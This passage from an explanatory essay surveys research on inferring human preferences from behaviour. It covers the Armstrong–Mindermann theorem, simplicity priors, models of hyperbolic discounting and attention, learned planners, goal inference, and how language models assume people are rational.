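max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)).

Whatever policy the helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. The reasoning is the same as with the cake. Take the reward function with the biggest gap between its best and worst policies. Reversing its sign makes the best policy the worst and the worst the best. Any policy's regrets under the two versions therefore add up to the gap, so at least one of them is at least half of it. Everitt's group was studying AI systems that see a corrupted version of their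 reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to a helper who sees only a person's behaviour, which they treat as a corrupted version of the best policy for her.

The bound describes the worst case, not how likely it is. A helper who is 90 per cent sure that a woman loves cake should bring all ten slices, because the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. But he can't have got the 90 per cent from watching her eat unless he assumed something about her planner.

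### Why simplicity doesn't help

When two explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. We might hope it would rule out the explanation that a man eats cake because he hates it and always does what he hates.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They then show that strange explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest explanation there is:

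1. Take the shortest program that produces any planner and reward compatible with the person's policy. Suppose it is a million bits long.
2. Applying that planner to that reward gives the policy, so a slightly longer program can produce the policy itself.
3. A few more lines turn the policy into a planner that follows it whatever the reward, along with a reward of zero for everything. This pair describes a creature of habit.
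4. A few different lines give a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else, along with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. This pair describes someone who wants nothing except to behave exactly as she does. Reversing both signs gives someone who hates everything she does.

Each of these "degenerate" pairs might be, say, 1,000,200 bits long. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if such steps never add more than c bits. Ordinary programming languages can express all these steps briefly.

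Reversing the signs also works for sensible explanations. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. Suppose a psychologist wrote a perfect account of a woman's values and every bias that keeps her from realising them. An account in which she has the opposite values and is systematically bad at pursuing them would fit her behaviour equally well and be only slightly longer. A machine that acted on this account would try to bring about what she least wants.

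An explanation that is only slightly longer can still be far less probable. The usual way to turn Kolmogorov complexity into probabilities halves the probability for every extra bit. If the sensible explanation were the shortest, a degenerate one 200 bits longer would be less likely by a factor of 2²⁰⁰. The proof shows that the degenerate explanations are close to the shortest, but it doesn't rule out that the sensible one is shorter still.

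### The part that is still a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that Occam's razor favours the wrong explanation depends on the sensible explanation being much more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, and give three arguments. First, a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias in every situation, such as how far an irrelevant number will shift what someone pays for chocolate, and why it shifts what she pays for wine less. Second, people disagree about what is rational. In 1984 Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Third, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without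 finding a simple method for separating wants from errors.

The arguments from biases and from past failure show that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is complicated, but the behaviour is complicated too. If people really do have goals that they pursue imperfectly, the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour might work by representing those goals. The laws of physics also took a long time to find, and few people conclude from this that the laws must be more complex than the events they explain.

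The argument from disagreement is better. If an American and an Indian would divide the same behaviour into wants and errors differently, choosing one division takes information that isn't in the behaviour. It could take very little, since three bits are enough to choose between eight divisions. But if Christiano is right that people are not rational agents plus noise, the shortest program may contain nothing that corresponds to a planner and a reward. Onlookers would then have to supply the whole division, and the conjecture would probably be true.

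The machine-learning conference NIPS accepted *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) after reviewing an earlier draft. One reviewer called the draft's assumption about complexity strong and unjustified, but found the explanation in the authors' reply convincing. The same reviewer thought the main contribution was the result about simplicity, and the regret bound added little to the earlier work by Everitt's group. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without studying any humans.

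If the conjecture is true, an observer who picks the simplest explanation will reject the sensible one. Even if it is false, the sensible explanation is one of several short ones, and simplicity is at best a weak reason to choose it over its opposite.

### Other measures of simplicity

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is written "0" and every other explanation takes pages, but they would have to know the sensible explanation first. Translating between two languages adds only a fixed amount to any program's length, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages, and nobody has agreed on what makes a language reasonable. If two explanations differ by only a few bits, such as the bits needed for two minus signs, the shorter one in one language can easily be the longer one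 in another.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length. This doesn't rule out the creature of habit, whose planner just follows the policy and so runs as fast as any. It does seem to penalise the woman who wants only to behave as she does, because her planner has to check every possible action against the policy. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone, or of the planner alone, doesn't work either, because the creature of habit has the simplest possible reward and the other two degenerate pairs have very simple planners. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex also fails, because we could treat the person as a creature of habit in some states and as wanting only to behave as she does in the rest.

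When two theories in physics make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one an engineer believes. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer who believed this silly theory would still build the same satellites. Two accounts of someone's preferences can also make identical predictions, but a machine that tries to satisfy those preferences will do very different things depending on which account it uses. A reader's comment on the post gives the example of a man who drinks a lot of coffee and has never tried heroin. A machine might conclude that he drinks so much coffee by mistake and doesn't really want it. It might also conclude that he really wants heroin and is making a mistake by not taking it, since he would probably want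 more once he had tried it.

### Looking inside the head

If behaviour isn't enough, the observer could try to find out how the person makes decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She matches his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that he is unlikely to have the tens. Or perhaps she is in love with him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. She acts rationally in both cases, though her rewards are exact opposites.

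If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. If it estimated her chance of winning from the cards and matched the bet when that chance was above a half, she would be after the money. If it estimated the chance from Bob's manner and matched the bet when it was below a half, she would be after Bob. We could learn more from the code than from her move alone, but only if variables with names like "chance of winning" represent what their names suggest, and we have no such labels for the parts of a brain.

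Sometimes even an agent's complete program doesn't settle what it wants. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong imagines a machine whose whole program is to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, then press a second button until the outsider flips it back. We could say that the machine wants to press the first button and the switch stops it, as coercive brain surgery might stop a person. We could also say that it always wanted to press the second button and the switch lets it, or that the switch changes which button it enjoys. A similar question arises when an advertisement leads someone to buy a product. She may have learned about something she already wanted, or the advertisement may have overridden what she wanted.

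One reader replied that the machine is too simple to be a fair test. With a living creature, we could check whether flipping the switch reduces its biological fitness, and if so, treat the flip as damage. This settles the question only if we assume that creatures want what is good for their fitness. People who use contraception give us reason to doubt that, because they choose to have fewer children than they could.

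### How do people manage it?

People often agree when they guess someone's aims. For example, people who see the cake eater agree that he doesn't hate cake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people who agree about someone's aims must share normative assumptions. Davidson's and Lewis's principles of charity are such assumptions, and so is the much weaker assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want.

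In the comments on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, one reader argues that a machine might need only a few such assumptions, all of them obvious. That morning he had picked up a knife in his kitchen and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which he thinks rules out any reward function on which he wanted to be stabbed. Each such example also rules out many other harmful reward functions. Armstrong answers that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but a great many others remain, and that somebody who keeps adding examples until only the right one is left has in effect written it out by hand.

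The theorem is consistent with both, because it shows that an observer needs some assumption, but not that good assumptions are rare or hard to state. In the knife example, the reader can rule out that the man wants to be stabbed only by assuming that he doesn't do the opposite of what he wants, but hardly anyone would dispute that assumption. The harder cases are those where people disagree, such as whether someone who works through every weekend loves her job or can't stop. Armstrong adds that he doesn't want to abandon inverse reinforcement learning and is trying to make it work. His attempt to spell out the assumptions has turned out to be "a long and complicated process". He starts from the comparisons people make in their heads, such as wishing to be rich and not poor, and tries to combine them into a single utility function.

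Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic view of how a machine might learn what people prefer. On the optimistic view, people label a few examples for the machine. They might specify that a certain effect of irrelevant numbers is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that people often fail to think of options they have never seen. Once the machine has a rough model of what a preference is, it can learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels. Without those examples, it could treat everything in a library as more behaviour to predict. It would learn that people write sentences about wanting things, but would have no reason to treat those sentences as true.

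On the pessimistic view, preferences and biases are too closely connected to be told apart from a few examples. The brain reuses its parts, and some moral feelings about purity seem to rely on the same machinery as disgust. Armstrong thinks the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay is formally similar to a taste, while racial bias and hindsight bias differ greatly from it and from each other. If this view is right, a machine that learned from a few examples would classify familiar cases correctly but misclassify new ones. Making it more intelligent wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help a machine trained to recognise animals from mislabelled photographs.

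Armstrong wrote this before language models could write about people's motives as fluently as they do now. These models are trained on the kind of writing he had in mind, and they readily describe the cake eater as liking cake, which suggests that the optimistic view is right about ordinary cases. It is less clear what they can add where the writers disagree.

Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone may spend her evenings watching television and still approve when an assistant suggests a walk. If her preferences are the same in both cases, the mismatch must come from biases that affect doing and approving differently. The comparison could reduce the number of examples a machine needs, but it doesn't show whether her actions or her approval is closer to her preferences. She might approve of walks mainly because she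 would like to be someone who takes them.

### When the bias is in what the person notices

The theorem allows for any planner, even an absurd one, which leaves open whether the problem remains when the observer considers only a few realistic biases. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a case with only two possibilities: either a person sees the results of her choices correctly, or she has one particular bias. It assumes that she wants good results, learns sensibly from what she thinks she sees, and sometimes tries other options in case they are better. The observer sees her choices but not their results.

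Suppose she has lunch at one of four restaurants every day. Each meal is either good or bad, and her bias is fixed: she recognises a good meal with probability u and mistakes a bad one for good with probability v. If a restaurant's real chance of serving a good meal is μ, the chance that she thinks her meal there was good is

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

The table uses numbers from one of the simulations, with u = 0.75 and v = 0.15.

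| Restaurant | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a meal is good | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Chance that she thinks it is good | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

Now imagine an unbiased diner in another town, where the restaurants really do have the chances in the bottom row. If both women start with the same beliefs, they have the same kinds of experiences, learn the same things from them and choose each restaurant with the same probability every day. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer who sees only their choices can never tell them apart. Computer programs that they trained to do it were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. An observer who also knew how good the meals really were could soon tell which woman was biased.

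In this example the bias does little harm. Restaurant C is the best in both rows, so an observer who wrongly assumes the woman is unbiased will still recommend the right restaurant. The order stays the same whenever u is greater than v. But the simulations also included a case with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, in which a restaurant that is good 60 per cent of the time seems good 50 per cent of the time, and one that is good 20 per cent of the time seems good 70 per cent of the time. A woman with this bias would come to prefer the worst restaurant, like the man who eats cake because he hates it, and the observer would recommend it to her.

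Confirmation bias works differently, because it depends on what the person already believes. In the model, someone with this bias always notices good results, but the more she expects of an option, the less likely she is to notice a bad result. In one version, someone who expects 90 per cent of her meals to be good notices only one bad meal in a hundred. She can therefore get stuck with a worse option. In 4,000 simulations, the person started with a good opinion of an option that paid off half the time, although another paid off 80 per cent of the time. In 1,824 of them, she was stuck with the worse option by the end of 1,000 rounds, more and more convinced that it nearly always paid off.

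An observer who suspects this bias can test for it by making the user's favourite option fail on purpose. An unbiased user notices the failures and soon switches to another option, while a biased one explains them away and stays. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to make the two kinds of user behave very differently. When the observer had to wait for the user to choose the option, the test took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experienced only about 10 failures. The simulated bias was extreme, with the biased users noticing only about one failure in 3,600 at the start of the test. As the bias gets weaker, the two kinds of user behave more alike and the test eventually stops working.

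The same test can fail to detect a fixed bias. If a woman overlooks some good meals but never mistakes a bad one for good (v = 0), she will notice every forced failure, just as an unbiased person would, and the observer will learn nothing about her bias. If she sometimes mistakes bad meals for good ones, forced failures should affect her less than they would affect an unbiased person, but Biechy and colleagues have not worked out how well a test could detect the difference. They also leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

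They don't recommend trying this on real users, because sixteen failures in a row would make most people give up on a product and because they think designers should never fabricate results. Instead, they propose showing people real evidence against their beliefs, with their consent and when little is at stake. Someone who keeps a belief after such a test might still turn out to be right.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers what a person would do after forced failures, because her policy includes her response to every situation. The test can work only because Biechy and colleagues assume that she is one of two kinds of person and that both kinds want the same thing. A real woman who went back to a restaurant after sixteen bad lunches might have a strong confirmation bias, or she might be going for a reason other than the food, such as seeing the waiter.

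## Can biases be modelled or learned along with preferences?

Testing for confirmation bias with forced failures works only if the observer already knows what the person wants. Usually the observer knows neither her preferences nor her biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict her behaviour well and still be wrong about what she values. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, her behaviour alone can't correct this mistake, so the observer has to add assumptions. Evans and colleagues specified a few kinds of error that people make, then used a computer to infer which combinations of errors and preferences best explain what someone did.

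### Hyperbolic discounting

Suppose a woman can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow, and takes the $100. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the 30 days are up and she can have the $100 at once, she changes her mind and takes it.

No discount factor can explain this. If each day of delay multiplies the value of money by γ, the $110 is always worth 1.1γ times as much as the $100, whether the choice is today or a month away, so she should choose the same way both times. Psychologists explain the reversal by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay d keeps only a fraction

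1 / (1 + kd)

of its value, where k measures how impatient she is. If k = 1 and d is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55 to her now, much less than $100 today. Seen from 30 days away, the $100 is worth 100/31 ≈ 3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.44. The first day of waiting halves the value of a reward, while the 31st takes off only about 3 per cent.

### Alice and Beth go to lunch

Someone who discounts like this makes plans she later abandons. Evans and colleagues compare two such people, Alice and Beth, who differ in whether they foresee this. Each sets out for lunch in a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. One branch, D1, is near the starting point, and the other, D2, is on the shortest route to the café.

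The model gives each restaurant one utility on arrival and another a step later, because tempting food is often enjoyable at first and regrettable afterwards. In an example with invented numbers, a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, while the café is worth 5 and then 10. D1 is three steps from the start and D2 is four. The café is six steps away by the short route and eight by a detour that avoids D2. With k = 1, the discounted values are:

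| Where she is | Donut at D1 | Donut at D2 | Café, short route | Café, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Outside D2 | – | 7.0 | 4.2 | – |

Alice is naive, meaning she expects to keep ranking the options as she does now. Going to the café by the short route looks best, so she sets off. When she is outside D2, she values the donut more than the café, so she goes in. Her path would be odd if she simply wanted a donut, because D1 was closer, or if she simply wanted the café, because she stopped before she got there.

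Beth has the same tastes and impatience, but she is sophisticated, meaning she correctly predicts how she will feel outside D2. She knows the short route would end with a donut, which is worth only 1.0 to her from where she stands. The detour is worth 1.6, so she takes it. If the detour were closed, she would go straight to D1.

In the model, the expected utility of an action a in state s, at a delay of d steps, is

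EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)].

The two women differ only in how they predict a′, their next action. Alice predicts it as if she will choose with a delay of d + 1. Beth predicts it with a delay of 0, which is the delay that will actually apply when she chooses. Both follow the softmax formula with rationality parameter β, so they also make random mistakes.

### Working back from the path

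The observer sees only the path. He doesn't know how much the person likes each restaurant, which ones she believes are open, whether she discounts hyperbolically, whether she is naive or sophisticated, or the values of k and β. Evans and colleagues infer all of these together. The method is Bayesian, like Ramachandran and Amir's, but each hypothesis describes a whole person and not just a reward function:

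P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

They treated all values within fixed ranges as equally likely beforehand and had a computer check every combination on a grid.

After seeing Alice's path, the computer concludes that she either chooses almost at random or is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to walk past D2. If the town also has a noodle shop that is closed, Beth may have taken her path because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. One path isn't enough to tell whether this explanation is right, but the computer can calculate how the conclusion about her preferences depends on what she believed. She probably likes noodles if she was confident the shop was open, but her path is no evidence about noodles if she knew it was closed.

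In one case, the observer sees the same person go to lunch three times. She eats donuts twice and takes Beth's detour to the café once. The model still gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers donuts and can explain the café trip only as a random slip. The probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, but it rises if the observer starts out thinking that large random slips are unlikely.

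"Prefers" here means that the café has the higher utility before discounting. This is a normative assumption, because it counts what she wants from a distance as her preference and what she wants at the door as a temptation. Few people would object to it for the smoker who wishes to quit. It is less obviously right for a man who plans every morning to work through the evening and every evening goes out with his friends instead. The model would treat his plans as his preference and his evenings out as giving in to temptation, but he may make the plans out of guilt and enjoy his life more than he would if he kept to them.

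### Do people explain the paths the same way?

Nobody could look up Alice's true preferences, so Evans and colleagues compared their model with human judges.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that she had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier trips that suggested she liked the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or a long walk.

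In the second experiment, the judges saw no earlier trips, didn't know whether the person was well informed, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. One wrote of Alice's path, "He did not know there was a closer location", meaning D1. The model's three most probable explanations for each path were also the judges' three most common ones.

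In the third, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result doesn't show that most people would agree with the model. But it suggests people don't just count choices, since hardly anyone who did that would have picked the café.

Agreement with human judges is also a limited test. If people blame temptation for what is really a change of taste, a model that agrees with them will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among their priorities for further work.

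### Learning the planner from data

Evans and colleagues had to put each bias into their model by hand. People have many biases, some of which nobody has described yet, and modelling the wrong one can make the inferred preferences less accurate. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who knew only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing all night.

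Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner itself. They used a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a policy. If the rewards are known, a computer can adjust the network until it behaves as the person does. Once the network is trained, the computer can hold it fixed and adjust the rewards instead, until the network's policy matches what the person did on a new map. If it has to learn both at once with no other information, it can't tell someone who pursues a reward from someone who avoids the opposite one. The researchers tried two ways round this:

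- **Algorithm 1** needs to know what the person wanted in some of the tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
- **Algorithm 2** needs the person to be close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated agent that never makes a mistake, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

Both also assume that the person plans the same way in similar tasks. The researchers call this a strong assumption, because people may use rules of thumb for particular kinds of task.

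They tested the algorithms on simulated people walking round a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Six of them chose without noise. One of these was optimal, and the others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six had the same traits but chose by the softmax formula. Each method received 8,000 examples of behaviour, and Algorithm 1 also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows the share of the highest possible reward that a perfect planner would collect by relying on the inferred rewards, averaged over all 12 simulated people.

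| Method | Share of the highest possible reward |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the assumption that people are optimal | 67.0% |
| Network trained on the assumption that people are Boltzmann rational | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 | 86.4% |
| Algorithm 2 without the first stage | 2.6% |
| Exact calculation instead of a network, with no biases | 71.9% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming either of the standard models. But nearly all of Algorithm 2's success came from its first stage, which assumes that people are close to optimal. Without that stage, the inferred rewards were almost useless, although the predictions were better. When the researchers moved the walls, this version predicted an optimal person's moves correctly 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the full algorithm. This illustrates Christiano's point about the city planner,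 that a model can get better at predicting what someone does while getting worse at inferring what she wants.

The gain was limited because the network only approximates planning. When the simulated person was optimal, exact calculation recovered rewards worth 98.1 per cent of the maximum, compared with 86.9 per cent for Algorithm 1. Exact calculation also beat both algorithms on the five biased simulated people who chose without noise, even though it made no allowance for their biases. Its average is low because it did badly when choices were noisy, scoring 8.7 per cent on an otherwise unbiased person who chose by the softmax formula.

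Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need some knowledge of human biases as well as data. Better networks could reduce the errors in planning, but the two algorithms would still rest on normative assumptions, because somebody would have to say what people wanted in some cases or assume that people are nearly rational.

### When a bias tells the observer more

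In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that an observer who knows someone's exact bias can sometimes learn more from her than from a perfectly rational person.

They describe biases as changes to the Bellman equation, which a perfect planner uses to work out the value of each state:

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)]

In words, the value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes of the best available action. Chan and colleagues changed one part of the equation at a time.

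| Part of the equation | Change | The person described |
|---|---|---|
| max | Replace it with a softmax | She usually picks the best action, but sometimes slips. |
| p(s′ \| s, a) | Make likely results more likely, or good results more likely | She overestimates her control over events, or she is an optimist. |
| r | Shrink large rewards and give losses extra weight | She hates losing more than she likes winning. |
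| The sum of r and γV(s′) | Count the largest reward instead of the total | She cares only about the best moment. |
| γ | Lower it, look only a few steps ahead, or discount hyperbolically | She is short-sighted or impatient. |

Suppose an observer wants to learn how much a driver cares about speed by watching her merge between two cars in another lane. If she plans far enough ahead, she merges and stays in her lane however much she cares about speed, so the observer learns nothing. If she is short-sighted and cares a lot about speed, she starts to overtake the car in front by going off the road, but if she cares less, she merges as before. An observer who knows she is short-sighted can therefore tell whether she cares a lot about speed.

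The simulation had four possible reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, watching her barely reduced the observer's uncertainty. When she planned three steps ahead, the observer learned about as much as if someone had narrowed the four possibilities down to two.

Random slips can help for the same reason. Their frequency shows how close the options are in value, as it did with the woman who sometimes skipped the café. Chan and colleagues proved that this advantage over rational behaviour has no upper limit. For any number of possible reward functions, there is a problem in which softmax behaviour fully reveals the correct one while rational behaviour gives no information about it.

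Chan and colleagues also simulated people with each bias in 20 small, randomly generated MDPs. For every bias except the one about losses, the observer learned more from people with at least one strength of the bias than from rational people, if he saw enough of their behaviour. He learned less from people with many other strengths of the bias. Chan and colleagues admit that the observer needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it. They also suggest that people might act short-sightedly on purpose when demonstrating a task to a robot.

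All of this assumes that the unmodified equation represents what the person wants and that every change to it is an error, which is debatable for some of the changes. A mountaineer who remembers only the summit may sincerely care more about the best moment of a trip than about the total. Chan and colleagues also note that changing r has exactly the same effect as giving the person a different reward function, so no behaviour could show whether she is biased about losses or just dislikes them more. They used simulated people, whose true reward they could set, partly because they couldn't check an inference about a real person without knowing what she wanted, which they would also have to infer.

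### Limited planning and limited attention

Some mistakes happen because planning is difficult. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, studied people who plan a few steps, carry them out and then plan again. In one of their puzzles, a player walks through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. A player who wants the blue gem uses her first key on the nearest door, without realising that she should have collected two other keys first. She can no longer reach the gem, but someone watching can still see that she wanted it.

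In their model, the player searches for a route by considering possible positions one at a time, usually the most promising first. She may stop searching after any of them, and then follows the best partial route she has found. She plans again when she reaches the end of that route or when something unexpected happens. To infer her goal, a computer keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a gem and a partial plan. After every move, it raises the weight of the guesses that match what she did and lowers the others. It extends a plan only when the player reaches the end of it, so it doesn't have to work out a perfect policy for every possible goal in advance.

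The researchers compared the planning model's results with the judgments of eight people who watched ten paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. The correlation was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with softmax noise. One reason is that softmax noise treats each wrong step as a separate slip. When a player turns back to fetch a key she had missed, the softmax model can count the return as a few more slips and still rate the gem she was heading for before as her likely goal. In the planning model, turning back is strong evidence of a new plan. Eight judges is a small number, but the method also did fairly well on paths made by five real players. Three-quarters of the way through, it had identified the right gem out of three 79 per cent of the time.

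The computer had to choose from a short list of goals. A later version, *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), proposes new goals as it goes along. If someone building words from lettered blocks puts "i" on top of "n", for example, it might propose "pink". Both versions make the normative assumption that a person who fails was attempting something sensible, and failed because she didn't think far enough ahead.

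People also fail to notice things. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who plans with a simplified picture of the road. Leaving out a parked car on the far side is harmless and saves effort. Leaving out a patch of ice can be dangerous, but someone who learned to drive in southern California might do it from habit. In the model, the probability that a driver uses a particular picture depends on how well she would drive using it, how many objects it contains, and her habits of attention.

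Standard IRL sometimes can't imitate such a driver. The researchers simulated one who tended to overlook ice and drove over each of two icy patches between traffic cones about equally often. They fitted an ordinary IRL model, which could attribute her behaviour to a liking for ice, more random noise or a different discount factor. The best-fitting version drove over the first patch, mostly avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach its destination. This is consistent with the result that some reward function always fits a policy, because the researchers allowed only a few kinds of extra reward. The experiment shows that the simple rewards an observer is likely to try may not fit.

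Banerjee and colleagues used their own model to estimate the strength of a simulated driver's habits from 80 short drives, or 12 minutes of driving, in scenes recorded from real traffic. In a simpler simulation, they measured a tendency to overlook traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to overlook parked cars, because the penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers in the model nearly always pay attention to one, whatever their habits. As in the tennis study, the researchers assumed they already knew the reward. They left inferring rewards and habits together, and testing the method on human drivers, for later work.

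### How people infer goals

People infer each other's goals all the time, and their methods might be worth copying. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that we expect others to pursue their goals efficiently, given their beliefs, and that we work backwards from their actions to their goals. The paper compares this with vision, in which the brain works back from a flat image to the solid objects that could have produced it. Many different objects could produce the same image, just as many different goals could produce the same actions, so in both cases we need prior knowledge to choose between them. Even babies between six and twelve months old expect a moving shape to take the most efficient path to its goal, and to change its path if an obstacle disappears.

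*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea with stories about a student choosing lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes visit a campus that has only two parking spots. The student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck nearby. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the other spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked, then goes back to the Korean truck. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he thought the Mexican truck would be there, even though it never appears.

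The umbrella problem, in which beliefs and desires could be traded off against each other without limit, doesn't arise here. The model assumes that how much the student likes a truck doesn't depend on where it is parked, that he believes what he sees, and that he would rather walk less. The observer can also compare the choice he makes before seeing the second spot with the one he makes afterwards.

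Sixteen people judged the student's desires and beliefs in 73 versions of the story. The model's estimates correlated with their judgments at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A model in which the student always knew where the trucks were did worse on desires, at 0.72, and couldn't predict the judgments about beliefs at all. The researchers had made 78 versions but left out five in which no rational person would have acted as the student did. The results therefore show that people reason like the model when behaviour makes sense, but they don't show how people interpret behaviour that doesn't.

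### Language models and large records of choices

People may overestimate how rational others are, and some language models seem to have learned to do the same. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models released in 2024 to predict which of two gambles people would choose, using 9,831 problems that real people had answered. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule "take the gamble that pays more on average", compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

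In a second task, GPT-4o and human judges inferred what someone liked from the set of objects she picked, and their answers had a correlation of 0.97. A researcher who used human judgment as the standard would therefore have rated the model nearly perfect, even though it was poor at predicting what people do. Newer models may predict better.

Liu and colleagues treat the gamble with the higher average payment as the rational choice, which is also a normative assumption. Someone who prefers a certain $5 to an even chance of $11 may value each extra dollar less than the last, which is consistent with expected utility theory.

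Other researchers fit models directly to what people do. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, trained a single model on 7,036,442 choices from 137 psychology experiments. It takes a written record of an experiment and predicts which button the participant will press next. Each of its several memory layers stores whatever it failed to predict and gradually forgets it. In 47 of 62 studies, the model predicted new choices better than Centaur, the researchers' earlier and much larger language model trained on human behaviour. It also reproduced 50 of the 67 effects tested, most reliably in experiments on learning and exploration.

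This model describes human choice better than the softmax formula does, but no part of it represents what the participant wants. It predicts slips and considered decisions in the same way, so it requires no normative assumption and can't be used to identify which choices were mistakes.

Records like these might still supply what Shah's first algorithm needs. In many laboratory tasks, participants earn points or money, so the experimenter knows fairly well what they are trying to get. A computer could learn from those tasks how people fall short of their goals, and use that to infer what they want elsewhere. This would work only if the participants really cared about the points or money, and if people make the same kinds of mistakes in ordinary life as in the laboratory.

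## How far wrong is the inference when the model of the person is wrong?

Even a model fitted to millions of laboratory choices describes people imperfectly, so anyone who infers preferences from behaviour has to use a model that is partly wrong. This is a minor problem if small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred reward function, but it puts the whole approach in doubt if they can make the reward function completely wrong.

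### Why more data can make things worse

Suppose a woman has nine days to write a report. The work is tedious, but she wants to get it done. Each morning for eight days she decides to start tomorrow, and on the ninth day she writes it. An observer assumes that she is Boltzmann rational with β = 1, and that the report is worth either 1 or −1 to her after subtracting the effort.

If it is worth 1, she loses almost nothing by putting it off for a day, because she can still write it later. The model therefore gives her about a 50 per cent chance of waiting each day. If it is worth −1, the chance is 73 per cent. So each day of waiting multiplies the odds that she doesn't care by 0.73/0.5, or about 1.46. If he started with even odds, they are about 10 to 1 after six days. With a later deadline, 20 days of waiting would make them about 2,000 to 1.

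The observer doesn't consider the correct explanation, that she always prefers to start tomorrow, so more data makes him surer of a wrong one. If he only lacked data, several explanations would fit, and he could see that he didn't know which was right.

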